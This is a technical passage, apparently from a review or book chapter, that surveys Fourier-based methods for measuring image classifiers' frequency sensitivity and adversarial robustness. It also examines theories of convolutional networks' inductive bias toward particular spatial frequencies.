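A removal test can also miss redundant information. If two bands identify a truck equally well, removing either one may cost no accuracy, although the network uses both. Retraining reveals what information each band contains. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, filtered ImageNet pictures down to bands 15 cycles wide and trained a new network on each band:

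| Frequencies kept (cycles per image) | Ordinary network | Network trained on that band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 11.4% | 58.6% |
| 30 to 45 | 0.3% | 59.8% |
| 60 to 75 | 0.2% | 58.7% |
| 90 to 105 | 0.2% | 56.2% |
| Nearly all (0 to 145) | 73.2% | 73.2% |

The higher bands contain enough information to recognise more than half the pictures, but the ordinary network could not use that information without the lower bands. It did use the higher bands in normal pictures, since its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 63.1% when a filter removed everything above 65 cycles. A network trained on the filtered pictures reached 72.1%, so a network can do nearly as well without the fine detail that the ordinary one relied on.

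Regularisation toward low frequencies had a similar effect in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Krishnamachari and colleagues. On images containing only frequencies within 5 cycles of the centre of the spectrum, the naturally trained network had an accuracy of 18.6%, compared with 78.3% for the regularised network.

### Learned Fourier masks

An experimenter can also let an optimisation program choose which frequencies to keep. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, took a trained network, fixed its weights and placed an adjustable mask M in front of it. The mask multiplies each Fourier coefficient of the image by its own weight. The program looks for the mask that minimises

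Σ exp((loss with mask − loss without mask)²) + λ · (sum of the mask's absolute weights)

The first term keeps the network's loss unchanged, and the second pushes as many weights as possible to zero. The few frequencies with nonzero weights are enough for the network to match its original performance.

The experiments used a VGG11 network and 6,644 greyscale images from five ImageNet classes. Masks for single images kept very few frequencies. The filtered pictures looked like abstract textures to people, yet the network classified them as well as the originals. The opposite filter, which kept only the frequencies the mask had removed, left pictures that people could recognise but cut the network's performance by about 45%.

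Masks for a whole set of images showed that adversarial training shifted a network towards low frequencies. The size of the shift varied with direction, which is a reason to look at full heat maps as well as ring averages. Training on resized images also shifted networks towards low frequencies, while training on rotated images shifted them towards higher ones.

A mask shows one sufficient set of frequencies, which may not be the set the network normally uses. If two frequencies carry the same information, the penalty may keep one and delete the other, even though both have bright cells in a heat map. Single-image masks need more care because the program uses the correct class to adjust thousands of weights. It may build up evidence for that class, much as an adversarial attack builds up evidence for a wrong one. Karantzas and colleagues found that a linear classifier could identify an image's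 class from its mask alone. They take this as a sign that the important frequencies are specific to each class, but the program could also have encoded the class in the masks while fitting them.

### Margins along cosine directions

An experimenter can also measure the size of the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted class. The threshold maps described earlier similarly find the smallest harmful norm for each frequency. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2020) call this size the margin and measure it using only changes made of selected cosine patterns. A small margin means the network is sensitive to those patterns.

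For a linear classifier with a score m above the decision boundary and responses ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on to the allowed patterns, the margin is

m / √(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …)

With m = 2, a single pattern with a response of 0.25 has a margin of 8. If the change can combine 16 such patterns, the margin falls to 2. A group of patterns can therefore have a small margin even if each pattern's cell is dark.

The patterns come from the discrete cosine transform, which image compression also uses. It describes an image as a sum of products such as cos(a) · cos(b), where a varies down the image and b across it. Since

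cos(a) · cos(b) = ½ · cos(a + b) + ½ · cos(a − b)

each pattern combines stripes that slant in two opposite directions. If a network is sensitive to only one of these directions, a heat map can show it, but the cosine margins mix the two.

On CIFAR-10, the margins were more uniform across the spectrum than on the other datasets. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues take this as a sign that the network used features at all frequencies. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) attributes the less uniform margins on the other datasets to networks that mainly use low-frequency features. Both works caution that the cosine patterns only approximate the features a network uses, so patterns that match those features better could show a sharper transition between low and high margins.

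### Band-limited noise and contrast sensitivity

Noise restricted to a band tests many frequencies together, so it can miss a narrow peak in sensitivity. For a linear classifier and noise of norm v, the mean squared change in the score is v² times the average squared response in the band. If the classifier has a response of 1 to one of 100 independent patterns in the band and 0 to the rest, a wave of norm 4 matching that pattern changes the score by 4, while noise of norm 4 typically changes it by 0.4. Yin and colleagues' noise experiments on CIFAR-10 supported the broad pattern in their maps but couldn't confirm individual cells.

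Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also used filtered noise to measure contrast sensitivity, asking multimodal language models whether they could see a pattern. They compared each model's sensitivity curve with a standard human curve, which peaks at 4 to 6 cycles per degree of the visual field. Their 256-pixel test images represented 4 degrees, so this range corresponds to 16 to 24 cycles per image.

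Correlations with the human curve ranged from 0.31 for Qwen2.5VL-7B to 0.86 for the smaller Qwen2.5VL-3B. A high correlation means only that the model's curve has a similar shape to the human curve. LLaVA-1.5-7B came closest to the actual human sensitivities, although its correlation was just 0.54.

The answers also depended on the wording of the question. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used 25 versions of it, such as asking about a "motif" instead of a "pattern", and the InternVL2.5 models' answers often changed. The fitted curve also assumes that a model never reports a pattern at zero contrast. A model biased toward answering yes would break this assumption and could seem more sensitive than it is.

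A model could have high contrast sensitivity and still have a dark heat map. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used two classification tests to check for a connection. One added noise in a narrow frequency band, and the other weakened the image's own content in that band. They scaled both changes to produce the same average pixel error at every frequency. For InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, both tests reduced accuracy most near the frequencies where the model detected patterns best. Adding noise reduced accuracy more than weakening the content did. Both models come from one family and have a clear sensitivity peak. The frequencies a model detects best may not be the ones it relies on to classify images if its sensitivity curve is flat.

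### Why a dark cell does not show worst-case robustness

Unlike the experimenter who makes a heat map, an adversary can choose a wave's sign, phase and colour separately for each image, and can combine many frequencies.

The linear classifier shows how much this can matter. Suppose its margins have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and its response to every low-frequency pattern is 0.1. A single wave of norm 4 raises the error rate from 2.3% to only 3.1%, so all the central cells are dark. The frequencies from −4 to 4 in both directions contain 81 independent patterns. An adversary who combines them all gets a response of √81 · 0.1 = 0.9, so a change of the same norm lowers the score by 3.6 and raises the error rate to about 95%.

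Yin and colleagues expected something similar in real networks. They predicted that an adversary restricted to low frequencies would easily find errors in their naturally trained network, despite the dark centre of its map. They used this to explain why JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, does not protect a network against attacks.

Later tests support the prediction for a moderately wide low-frequency band, but less so at the very centre. Zhang, Luo and colleagues attacked an ImageNet network step by step while restricting which frequencies the attack could use:

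| Frequencies available to the attack (cycles per image) | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73.2% |
| 0 to 2 | 65.5% |
| 0 to 5 | 50.6% |
| 0 to 15 | 17.5% |
| 15 to 30 | 4.8% |
| 75 to 90 | 3.0% |

The network was least vulnerable at low frequencies, as a dark centre would suggest, but an attack on the lowest 15 cycles still removed about three quarters of its accuracy. The comparison is not quite even, because the band from 75 to 90 cycles has about eleven times as many frequencies as the band from 0 to 15, which gives the adversary more choice. Two steps of the attack, rounding changes to a fixed size per pixel and clipping them, also leak some energy into other frequencies, so some of the damage in the low-frequency rows may come from this leak.

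Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, found that restricting an attack to low frequencies clearly made it more effective against ImageNet networks with defences, but not against undefended ones. The defended networks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as the undefended ones, which suggests that the defences worked mainly against high-frequency changes. Krishnamachari and colleagues connect this result to their gradient curves, which peak at low frequencies for adversarially trained ImageNet networks and at higher frequencies for naturally trained ones.

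An unchanged prediction can also hide a change inside the network. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on shifted, rotated and otherwise altered pictures. Printing a misleading answer on the picture changed Qwen3-VL-2B's response in only 19% of trials. But the model's internal representations before and after had an average cosine similarity of 0.866, compared with about 0.99 for a sideways shift. These alterations were not single waves, but any score that counts changed answers can miss internal changes like these.

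### Which frequencies adversarial perturbations use

If adversaries exploit the weaknesses that a heat map shows, their perturbations should have most of their energy in its bright cells. Tsuzuku and Sato found this in 2018 for the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction given by the sign of the input gradient. They also found that universal perturbations, which other researchers had computed for six ImageNet networks, had more energy at low and middle frequencies than random noise does, in line with the heat maps. Both results contradicted the common belief that adversarial perturbations are always fine patterns.

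In 2019, Yin and colleagues used a stronger, multi-step attack. Against their naturally trained CIFAR-10 network, it produced perturbations with roughly equal energy at all frequencies. They describe these perturbations as more high-frequency than natural images, which have very little energy at high frequencies. Against the adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, much like natural images.

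Krishnamachari and colleagues (2023) found that the spectra of the attacks closely matched each network's gradient curve. For instance, when a network was pushed towards middle frequencies, attacks on it also used mostly middle frequencies. This agreement is partly automatic. For a linear classifier, the most damaging change of a given ℓ2 norm is a multiple of the gradient, so the two spectra have exactly the same shape. The 2018 agreement with heat maps is stronger evidence, because making a heat map does not involve gradients.

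A spectrum shows where a perturbation has energy, but not which frequencies cause the errors. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, tested this by filtering attacked images, starting with only the lowest frequencies and gradually adding higher ones. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy first rose to about 40%, as the images became clearer, and then fell to zero. At low frequencies, the networks did almost equally well on attacked and clean images, so the damage came from middle and high frequencies. For transformers, accuracy at low frequencies was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower on attacked images than on clean ones, and low and middle frequencies caused most of the damage. The same was true of adversarially trained convolutional networks.

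Chen and colleagues suggest defending convolutional networks by filtering out the harmful frequencies. But accuracy peaks at 40%, far below normal, and the attacks were not designed to get around the filter. An adversary who knew about it could search among the remaining frequencies, as Yin and colleagues had pointed out for JPEG compression.

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) attacked ImageNet-trained networks by changing only the phases of an image's waves, and found a similar split. The resulting distortion was mainly at high frequencies for a ResNet-50 and at low frequencies for three transformers. This appears to conflict with the gradient curve of Krishnamachari and colleagues, in which a transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies. The type of attack may explain the difference, because shifting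 a wave's phase changes the pixels in proportion to the wave's strength. A phase attack can therefore do more at low frequencies, where photographs have most of their energy. But the ResNet-50 was tested with the same images and attack, so the method alone doesn't explain why it differed from the transformers.

Kim and colleagues also combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these hybrids to the class of the image that supplied the phases and 0.3% to the class of the image that supplied the magnitudes. For the ResNet-50, the shares were 2.0% and 0.1%. Transformers in particular seem to depend on how the waves in an image line up. A heat map cannot measure this dependence, because it is made by adding a wave to the image without changing the waves already there.

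### Choosing a method

The costs below are for CIFAR-10 images and a sample of 1,000, except where the table says otherwise.

| Method | Question | Access needed | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | How often does one added wave cause errors? | Predicted classes | 514,000 classifications | Combinations of waves and changes tailored to an image |
| Input gradient | Which frequencies change the loss most for a tiny perturbation? | Derivatives of the loss | 1,000 forward and backward passes | Effects of larger waves; overall strength, if normalised |
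| Band removal | Which existing content does the network rely on? | Predicted classes | 6,000 classifications for five bands and the clean images | Redundant information; frequencies that images hardly contain |
| Training on one band | What information does the band contain? | Training data | One training run per band | What an existing network uses |
| Learned mask | Which small set of frequencies is enough? | Derivatives of the loss | One optimisation run per mask | Other sets that would work equally well |
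| Cosine margins | How small a change within chosen patterns alters the prediction? | Usually derivatives | One search per image and group of patterns | Direction of slanted stripes |
| Band-limited noise | How harmful is a typical mixture of nearby frequencies? | Predicted classes | 1,000 classifications per band | Narrow peaks |
| Contrast sensitivity | How faint a pattern can the model detect? | Yes-or-no answers | 40,000 questions per frequency, with 25 wordings | Whether the pattern disrupts recognition |
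| Adversarial search | How harmful is the worst change the search can find? | Usually derivatives | 20,000 forward and backward passes for 20 steps | Worse changes that the search misses |

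## What the map can and cannot show about inductive bias

A heat map describes a trained network, whose behaviour depends on its architecture, training data and training procedure together. Trained convolutional networks have frequencies at which a single wave changes many predictions, and Tsuzuku and Sato nevertheless used their maps to argue that the structure of convolution is the reason. If they are right, the bright cells reflect an inductive bias that convolutional networks share, whatever images they were trained on. The argument rests on a set of theorems and a comparison with networks that contain no convolution. The theorems are sound but do not determine which frequencies a network will be sensitive to, and the comparison has several possible explanations.

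### Why waves suit convolution

A convolutional layer replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours, using the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position. In one dimension, with borders that wrap around, a kernel h turns a row of N pixels X into

Z(m) = Σ h(a) · X(m+a)

where a runs over the positions in the kernel. Suppose X is a complex wave with k cycles, exp(2π√−1·k·m/N). Moving it by a pixels only multiplies it by exp(2π√−1·k·a/N), so

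Z(m) = H(k) · X(m), where H(k) = Σ h(a) · exp(2π√−1·k·a/N)

Convolving a wave of frequency k with a filter gives the same wave multiplied by the number H(k). Convolution is therefore "diagonal" in the Fourier basis, meaning it scales each wave separately and never turns one frequency into another.

With several channels, H(k) becomes a table with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. Stacked layers with nothing nonlinear between them multiply their tables together, one frequency at a time. Because waves are orthogonal, the energy of the result is a simple sum:

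output energy = Σ ‖H(k) · c(k)‖²

Here c(k) lists the strength of wave k in each input channel. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that, for any stack of linear layers that skip no pixels, the most amplified inputs can be chosen as single waves with some mix across the colour channels. An input of fixed energy produces the largest output when all its energy is in the frequency the stack amplifies most, in the colour mix it amplifies most.

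The words "can be chosen" are needed because frequencies can tie. If the weights are real numbers, k and −k always tie, so a real-valued wave does as well as a complex one. The best mix may also shift the wave in one colour channel relative to another by a fraction of a cycle. Neither grey waves nor random signs cover this case.

The result still holds with two common additions, skip connections and normalisation layers. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which only adds 1 to H(k) in each channel. After training, normalisation layers only rescale each channel.

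Layers that skip pixels change the result. If a layer keeps every s-th pixel in each direction, frequencies N/s apart merge, and the most amplified inputs become combinations of up to s² waves. That is up to four waves for one layer with s = 2, but the effect accumulates through a network. A Wide ResNet shrinks a CIFAR-10 image from 32 pixels per side to 8, so a combination can contain 16 waves. A ResNet-50 shrinks an ImageNet image from 224 pixels per side to 7, so a combination can contain 1,024. Even in the linear approximation, the input direction that such a network amplifies most need not resemble the wave represented by any single cell of a heat map.

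### The theorems fix the basis, not the frequency

Two small kernels show how much the theorems leave open. The kernel [1, 2, 1]/4 averages neighbouring pixels and has the response

H(k) = ½ + ½ · cos(2πk/N) = cos²(πk/N)

The kernel [−1, 2, −1]/4 subtracts the neighbours and has the response sin²(πk/N). On a row of 32 pixels, the responses are:

| Cycles per image | [1, 2, 1]/4 | [−1, 2, −1]/4 | Both, one after the other |
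|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three networks are convolutional with kernels three pixels wide, and all three satisfy the theorems. The first is most sensitive to flat shades, the second to the finest stripes, and the third to middle frequencies, where Tsuzuku and Sato also found ImageNet networks to be most vulnerable. These differences come from the weights, which are set by training. A kernel that only copies its input, [0, 1, 0], amplifies every pattern equally, so it is no more sensitive to waves than to other patterns.

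Convolution alone also does not favour any frequency before training. If a kernel's K weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the average of |H(k)|² over such kernels is K·σ² at every frequency k. Individual kernels have peaks and troughs, but their frequencies vary from kernel to kernel.

### What the theorems leave out

Real networks apply a nonlinear step, called an activation, after most layers. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. When the input is a pure wave, ReLU adds a constant and some harmonics, as clipping does on a black image, so these networks do mix frequencies.

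This mixing is essential to how waves affect the predicted class. The theorems concern the size of a hidden layer's output, but many networks then average each channel over all positions before choosing a class. In a linear network with wrap-around borders and no skipped pixels, that average is zero for every wave except a flat shade. The class scores would therefore depend only on the image's average colour, and no striped pattern could change them, however much the hidden layers amplified it. If such a network instead shrinks the image from 32 pixels to 8 on each side by skipping pixels, only waves whose frequencies are multiples of 8 in both directions can affect the scores. Maps of real networks have large bright regions at other frequencies, so the nonlinear steps must cause most of the effect. A ReLU can do this by turning part of a wave into a constant, which the averaging preserves.

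Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, is another nonlinear step that the theorems don't cover. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that max-pooling explains why LeNet and DenseNet were somewhat more robust to waves than the other networks. But the standard VGG design also has max-pooling layers, and on CIFAR-100 the VGG was the most sensitive network.

The theorems also assume that borders wrap around, while most networks surround the image with zeros. With 3 × 3 kernels, this mismatch affects the outermost ring of pixels in each layer. That ring is 2% of a 224 × 224 image and 12% of a 32 × 32 one, but 44% of the 8 × 8 grids deep inside a CIFAR-10 network.

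The theorems are therefore best treated as a reason to test networks with waves. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks are sensitive to them, and attributing any sensitivity to convolution requires a comparison with networks without convolution.

### The comparison with perceptrons

Tsuzuku and Sato compared their convolutional networks with a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The perceptron had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and its architecture did not encode which pixels are neighbours. On most of the datasets, its heat maps lacked the sensitive spots seen in the convolutional networks' maps, and waves changed fewer of its predictions overall. Tsuzuku and Sato take this contrast as support for their analysis and suggest that changing the architecture could defend against universal perturbations.

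The contrast is real, but the networks differed in much more than convolution. A perceptron of this shape has about 4 million weights on CIFAR-10, compared with roughly 36 million in the Wide ResNet. The perceptron trained for 50 passes through the data and the Wide ResNet for 200. Perceptrons are also much less accurate on CIFAR-10, typically classifying between half and two thirds of the images correctly. The paper doesn't report accuracy on unaltered images, so we can't tell how much the perceptron had learned that a wave could disrupt. LeNet is the closest match to the perceptron, since it is small and had the same training schedule. The selected wave changed 63% of LeNet's predictions on CIFAR-10, which suggests that size and training time don't fully explain the contrast.

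A further problem is that a network with wide gaps between its class scores, relative to the effect of a wave, will have a dark map even if it responds strongly to some frequencies and weakly to others. The overall scale of the scores can't lower a fool ratio by itself, because multiplying them all by ten changes no predictions. Testing with random noise of the same size as the waves would help to check for this problem, because wide gaps protect against both. Tsuzuku and Sato ran that control for the convolutional networks but not for the perceptron.

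Finally, the perceptron may be vulnerable to perturbations that aren't single waves. A network with a dark map can still be easy to fool with a combination of many frequencies. Experiments described below support this possibility, because an adversarial attack succeeded on every test image against fully connected networks, as it did against convolutional ones.

### Small kernels and smooth maps

In a convolutional network's heat map, the bright cells usually form regions because neighbouring cells have similar values. The theorems don't cover this, but Tsuzuku and Sato's experiment with 3 × 3 kernels does. The layers they trained to pick out one wave also responded strongly to waves at neighbouring frequencies, whether the target was (8,8), (8,16), (12,12) or (16,16).

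A small convolution kernel cannot isolate a single spatial frequency, as a one-dimensional example shows. Of the kernels three pixels wide, [−1, 1, −1]/3 is the best match for stripes that alternate at every pixel, which make 16 cycles in a row of 32 pixels. Its response is 1 at 16 cycles, 0.99 at 15, 0.80 at 12 and 0.33 at 8. A kernel as wide as the image could respond fully to one frequency and not at all to the next.

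We would therefore expect small kernels to produce smooth regions, whatever the data. Depth loosens this constraint, so a deep network can have fairly sharp peaks. For example, ten copies of the same layer in a row have a response of 0.88 at 15 cycles but only 0.11 at 12. Smoothness could also come from the data, since the spectra of photographs change gradually with frequency.

Tsuzuku and Sato point out that networks are sensitive to hundreds of orthogonal directions. The waves in the map are orthogonal, but when the map is smooth, a hundred neighbouring bright cells may reflect a few broad filters rather than a hundred separate weaknesses. A perceptron's first layer has a separate weight for every pixel, so it could treat neighbouring frequencies quite differently. If convolution causes the smoothness, a perceptron's map should vary more from cell to cell than a convolutional network's,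 by more than sampling error explains. Data that favour smooth spectra could hide this difference.

### Linear networks that prefer few frequencies

The theorems so far describe what a convolutional network does with given weights. In a separate line of theory, researchers study which weights training will find. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, studied this for networks with no nonlinear steps. Such a network computes a single weighted sum ⟨w,X⟩ of the pixels, however many layers it has. Fully connected and convolutional versions can represent exactly the same classifiers, so any difference in what they learn comes from how training acts on their parameters.

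They looked at two-class problems that a linear classifier can solve perfectly, where many choices of w fit the training data. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. If it drives the loss to zero and settles in one direction, a fully connected network ends up with the smallest ‖w‖₂ that separates the classes by a fixed margin. The number of layers makes no difference. A network with one convolutional layer and one final layer, with kernels as wide as the image, instead minimises

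Σ |ŵ(k)|

the sum of the magnitudes of w's Fourier coefficients.

Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small total squared weights across the layers. Because of the diagonal structure, each Fourier coefficient of w in a two-layer convolutional network is a product of one coefficient from each layer, ŵ(k) = p(k)·q(k). For a given ŵ(k), |p(k)|² + |q(k)|² is smallest when both factors have size √|ŵ(k)|, and it then equals 2·|ŵ(k)|. Adding up over frequencies gives the sum above. With L layers, the sum becomes L · Σ |ŵ(k)|^(2/L), which penalises many small coefficients even more relative to a few large ones. For more than two layers, the proof guarantees only a stationary point of this sum, which may not be its minimum.

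Suppose that two waves identify the class, and that wave A has strength 2 in the images and wave B has strength 1. A classifier with weights w_A and w_B must satisfy 2·w_A + w_B ≥ 1. The solutions are:

| | w_A | w_B |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (smallest sum of squares) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Convolutional (smallest sum of magnitudes) | 0.5 | 0 |

The convolutional network ignores wave B, although B carries information.

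A heat map of such a linear convolutional network would have a few isolated pairs of bright cells on a dark background. If the program doesn't clip the images, any cell where ŵ(k) is zero stays exactly at the clean error for every wave size and phase. Which cells are bright depends on the data, because the solution with the lowest penalty uses the frequencies that separate the classes best. The map of a fully connected network trained on the same data would have more cells with some response, and its brightest cell might be less bright.

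That last difference shows why a bright cell is a poor measure of overall robustness. In the example, an adversary who adds one wave of norm 1 can change the convolutional network's score by 0.5 and the fully connected network's by 0.4. If the adversary can add both waves at that size, the convolutional network's score still changes by at most 0.5, but the fully connected network's can change by 0.6. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) uses the same theorem to argue that even among linear models, the choice of architecture affects how robust the solution is.

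### Why broad bright regions don't settle the matter

The maps of trained networks look nothing like a few isolated cells, but this doesn't refute the theorem, because its conditions don't hold for them. The width of the kernel matters most. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, worked out what happens with narrower kernels in two-layer linear networks. For a kernel K pixels wide on a row of N pixels, the cost of a classifier w lies between

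2 · √(N/K) · ‖w‖₂ and 2 · √N · ‖w‖₂

Among classifiers with the same ‖w‖₂, the largest penalty is therefore at most √K times the smallest. On a row of 32 pixels, that factor is 5.7 for a full-width kernel and only 1.7 for a kernel three pixels wide. Training with small kernels thus only weakly favors classifiers that concentrate on a few frequencies, and the networks behave more like fully connected ones.

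For kernels two pixels wide, Jagadeesan and colleagues give an exact formula:

cost = 2√N · √( Σ |ŵ(k)|² / (1 + α·cos(2πk/N)) )

Here α is the number between −1 and 1 that minimizes the penalty for that classifier. With α = 0.9, the penalty weights the squared coefficient at the highest frequency 19 times as heavily as the one at the lowest, and the weight changes gradually in between. With α = −0.9, the lowest frequency gets the larger weight instead. Such a network favours a whole range of frequencies, low or high, depending on which suits the data. This theory therefore suggests that the map should show broad regions.

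Kernel size also mattered in their experiments with nonlinear networks. In ReLU networks trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the total squared weight was about 10.6 with 1 × 1 kernels, 4.9 with 3 × 3 and 3.9 with 8 × 8. Increasing the number of output channels from one to eight barely changed this total.

Nonlinear activations weaken the link further. A ReLU network behaves like a linear classifier only near a given image, and that classifier differs from image to image. Each one could depend on only a few frequencies, but if those frequencies differ between images, the map can show sensitivity across a broad range because it averages over images. Saturation can also make peaks look like plateaus.

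Even in linear networks, the preference for few frequencies depends on more than the architecture. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) reports that this preference is stronger in deeper networks but weakens if the initial weights are large. For a related type of deep linear network, *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) finds that the size of the training steps and the path of training also alter the preference. A broad region on the heat map therefore doesn't confirm or refute the frequency-sparsity result.

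### The argument from local kernels

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, propose that small kernels favour high frequencies. They argue from the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, by which a pattern confined to a few pixels can't also be confined to a few frequencies. A small kernel therefore spreads its response over the spectrum, and they conclude that networks built from small kernels end up with more of their sensitivity at high frequencies.

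The principle establishes that a filter's energy spreads across frequencies, but not whether it spreads toward high or low ones. For example, the kernel [1, 2, 1]/4 is only three pixels wide, yet it completely suppresses the highest frequency. The main step in the proof outline is an upper limit on the combined filter's total energy, which doesn't determine where in the spectrum that energy lies.

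Their experiments are stronger than the argument. On CIFAR-10 they trained four types of network with one or three hidden layers: fully connected, convolutional with full-width kernels, convolutional with small kernels, and "locally connected", which has small kernels but separate weights at each position. They attacked the networks and averaged the spectra of the perturbations. Perturbations for the small-kernel convolutional networks had the most high-frequency energy, especially with three hidden layers. Those for the locally connected networks had much less, so sharing weights across positions matters as well as kernel size. The linear versions all had clean accuracies between 35% and 41%, which removes one of the main objections to the perceptron comparison.

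The same experiments partly confirm the sparsity theorem. In linear networks with one hidden layer, the sum of Fourier magnitudes was 28% smaller with full-width convolution than with full connections, at almost the same ‖w‖₂. With three hidden layers, it was 35% smaller. But with small kernels and one hidden layer, it was 18% larger than with full connections, so the preference for few frequencies didn't carry over to the kind of convolution people use in practice.

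On MNIST, the differences between architectures disappeared. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute this to the lack of useful high-frequency information in the digits and conclude that the bias appears only with suitable data.

They also found that perturbations for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 had more low-frequency energy than those for a ResNet-18. This comparison is less certain because the text describes stopping the ResNet's training near 80% accuracy to match the transformers, but the list of accuracies gives 92%.

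### A test that could isolate inductive bias

To separate the possible causes of a bright region, an experimenter would have to vary each one while keeping the others fixed. A reasonable design for 32 × 32 images would cross four factors:

- **Architecture:** fully connected, locally connected, small-kernel convolution with pooling, the same without pooling, and a transformer.
- **Data:** the same images with three different spectra. Multiplying each Fourier coefficient by a fixed positive factor makes some frequencies stronger and others weaker, and loses no information because one can divide the factors out again.
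- **Training:** natural training and Gaussian augmentation.
- **Random seed:** five training runs for each combination, with different initial weights.

A bright region reflects an inductive bias if it differs between architectures and stays in place when the spectrum of the data changes. If it moves with the spectrum in the same way for every architecture, the data cause it. If it moves for one architecture but not another, that would mean the data and the architecture interact.

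The networks' clean accuracy has to match as well. Networks tend to learn low frequencies first, so stopping the better ones early to match accuracy could create the difference in frequency sensitivity being studied. It is safer to choose a task that every architecture can solve, or to compare the networks at several levels of accuracy.

Untrained networks are worth including in the design because they show how the architecture behaves before training. Their error rate can't measure sensitivity, since it is about 90% on ten classes with or without an added wave. A better measure is the change in class scores caused by the wave, divided by the change caused by random noise of the same norm. This ratio also removes differences in output scale between trained networks.

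Researchers have carried out several parts of such a test, mostly without heat maps. Ortega Caro and colleagues controlled the data by planting an artificial signal in every CIFAR-10 image, different for each class and confined to one band of frequencies. A network that picks up the signal can classify the test images almost perfectly, while one that misses it stays near the 41% that linear networks reach on ordinary images. For linear networks with three hidden layers, the accuracies were:

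| Architecture | Low-frequency signal | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 46% | 41% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Convolution, full-width kernels | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| Convolution, small kernels | 100% | 94% | 98% |

The signals had different strengths in the three bands, so only comparisons within a column are fair. In the last two columns, small-kernel convolution learned signals that the other architectures did not learn from the same data. This is good evidence of an inductive bias. The bias also depends on depth, since the small-kernel network with one hidden layer reached only 50% and 54%.

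In another version, they scattered the signal over randomly selected frequencies. When they reduced the selection from 20% to 10% of the spectrum, the accuracy of the linear full-width network rose from 70% to 80% and the accuracy of the fully connected network fell from 53% to 45%, as a preference for few frequencies would imply. But the small-kernel network did best in both cases, with 97% and 92%, so something other than sparsity must have helped it. They repeated this experiment five times, and the standard deviation between runs never exceeded three percentage points, far less than the gaps between architectures.

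In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) gave each frequency its own dataset. Every image was random noise plus or minus one faint wave, and only the sign of the wave revealed the class. They trained a new network on 10,000 images for each frequency and plotted the test accuracies in a grid laid out like a heat map. Each cell shows whether an architecture can learn from that frequency. This measures inductive bias more directly than testing whether a wave disrupts a network trained on photographs.

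A DenseNet fitted nearly all the training sets perfectly but generalised at only a few frequencies, although a plain linear classifier did better on the same task. The pattern of accuracy across frequencies differed between architectures, and accuracy became much more even when the experimenters removed the pooling layers.

Pooling has this effect because it merges frequencies unequally. Averaging each pair of neighbouring pixels into one value gives waves with 4 and 12 cycles across 32 pixels the same frequency, but keeps 85% of the slower wave's energy and only 15% of the faster one's. The signal therefore survives well if it is in the slower wave and the noise is in the faster one, but noise obscures it if they are the other way round. Tsuzuku and Sato's perceptron had neither convolution nor pooling, so part of what looks like a bias of convolution may come from pooling.

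Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also studied untrained networks, averaging the input gradients of many random initialisations to find the directions that each architecture favours before training. For a ResNet-18, these directions looked like combs of evenly spaced frequencies rather than single waves, which fits the theorem that layers that skip pixels combine several waves. The ranking of these directions predicted how well networks later learned from data that differed along each one.

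An architecture's preference for certain directions also mattered on real images. They rewrote CIFAR-10 to swap the content in an architecture's most favoured directions with the content in its least favoured ones. The swap loses no information, and the networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy fell significantly. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) also compares trained and untrained models, using a measure based on filtering images instead of adding waves.

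The opposite experiment keeps the architecture fixed and changes the data or the training. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* tested a ResNet-50 this way and found that its gradient curve shifted with both the dataset and the training penalty. On 25 ImageNet classes, the network had a clean accuracy of 84.4% when pushed towards low frequencies and 84.6% with natural training. Training on CIFAR-10 images with severe noise also shifted sensitivity towards low frequencies. Convolution therefore doesn't force a network to be sensitive to any particular frequency, even at nearly equal accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also obtained a different heat map for transformers by changing the training method.

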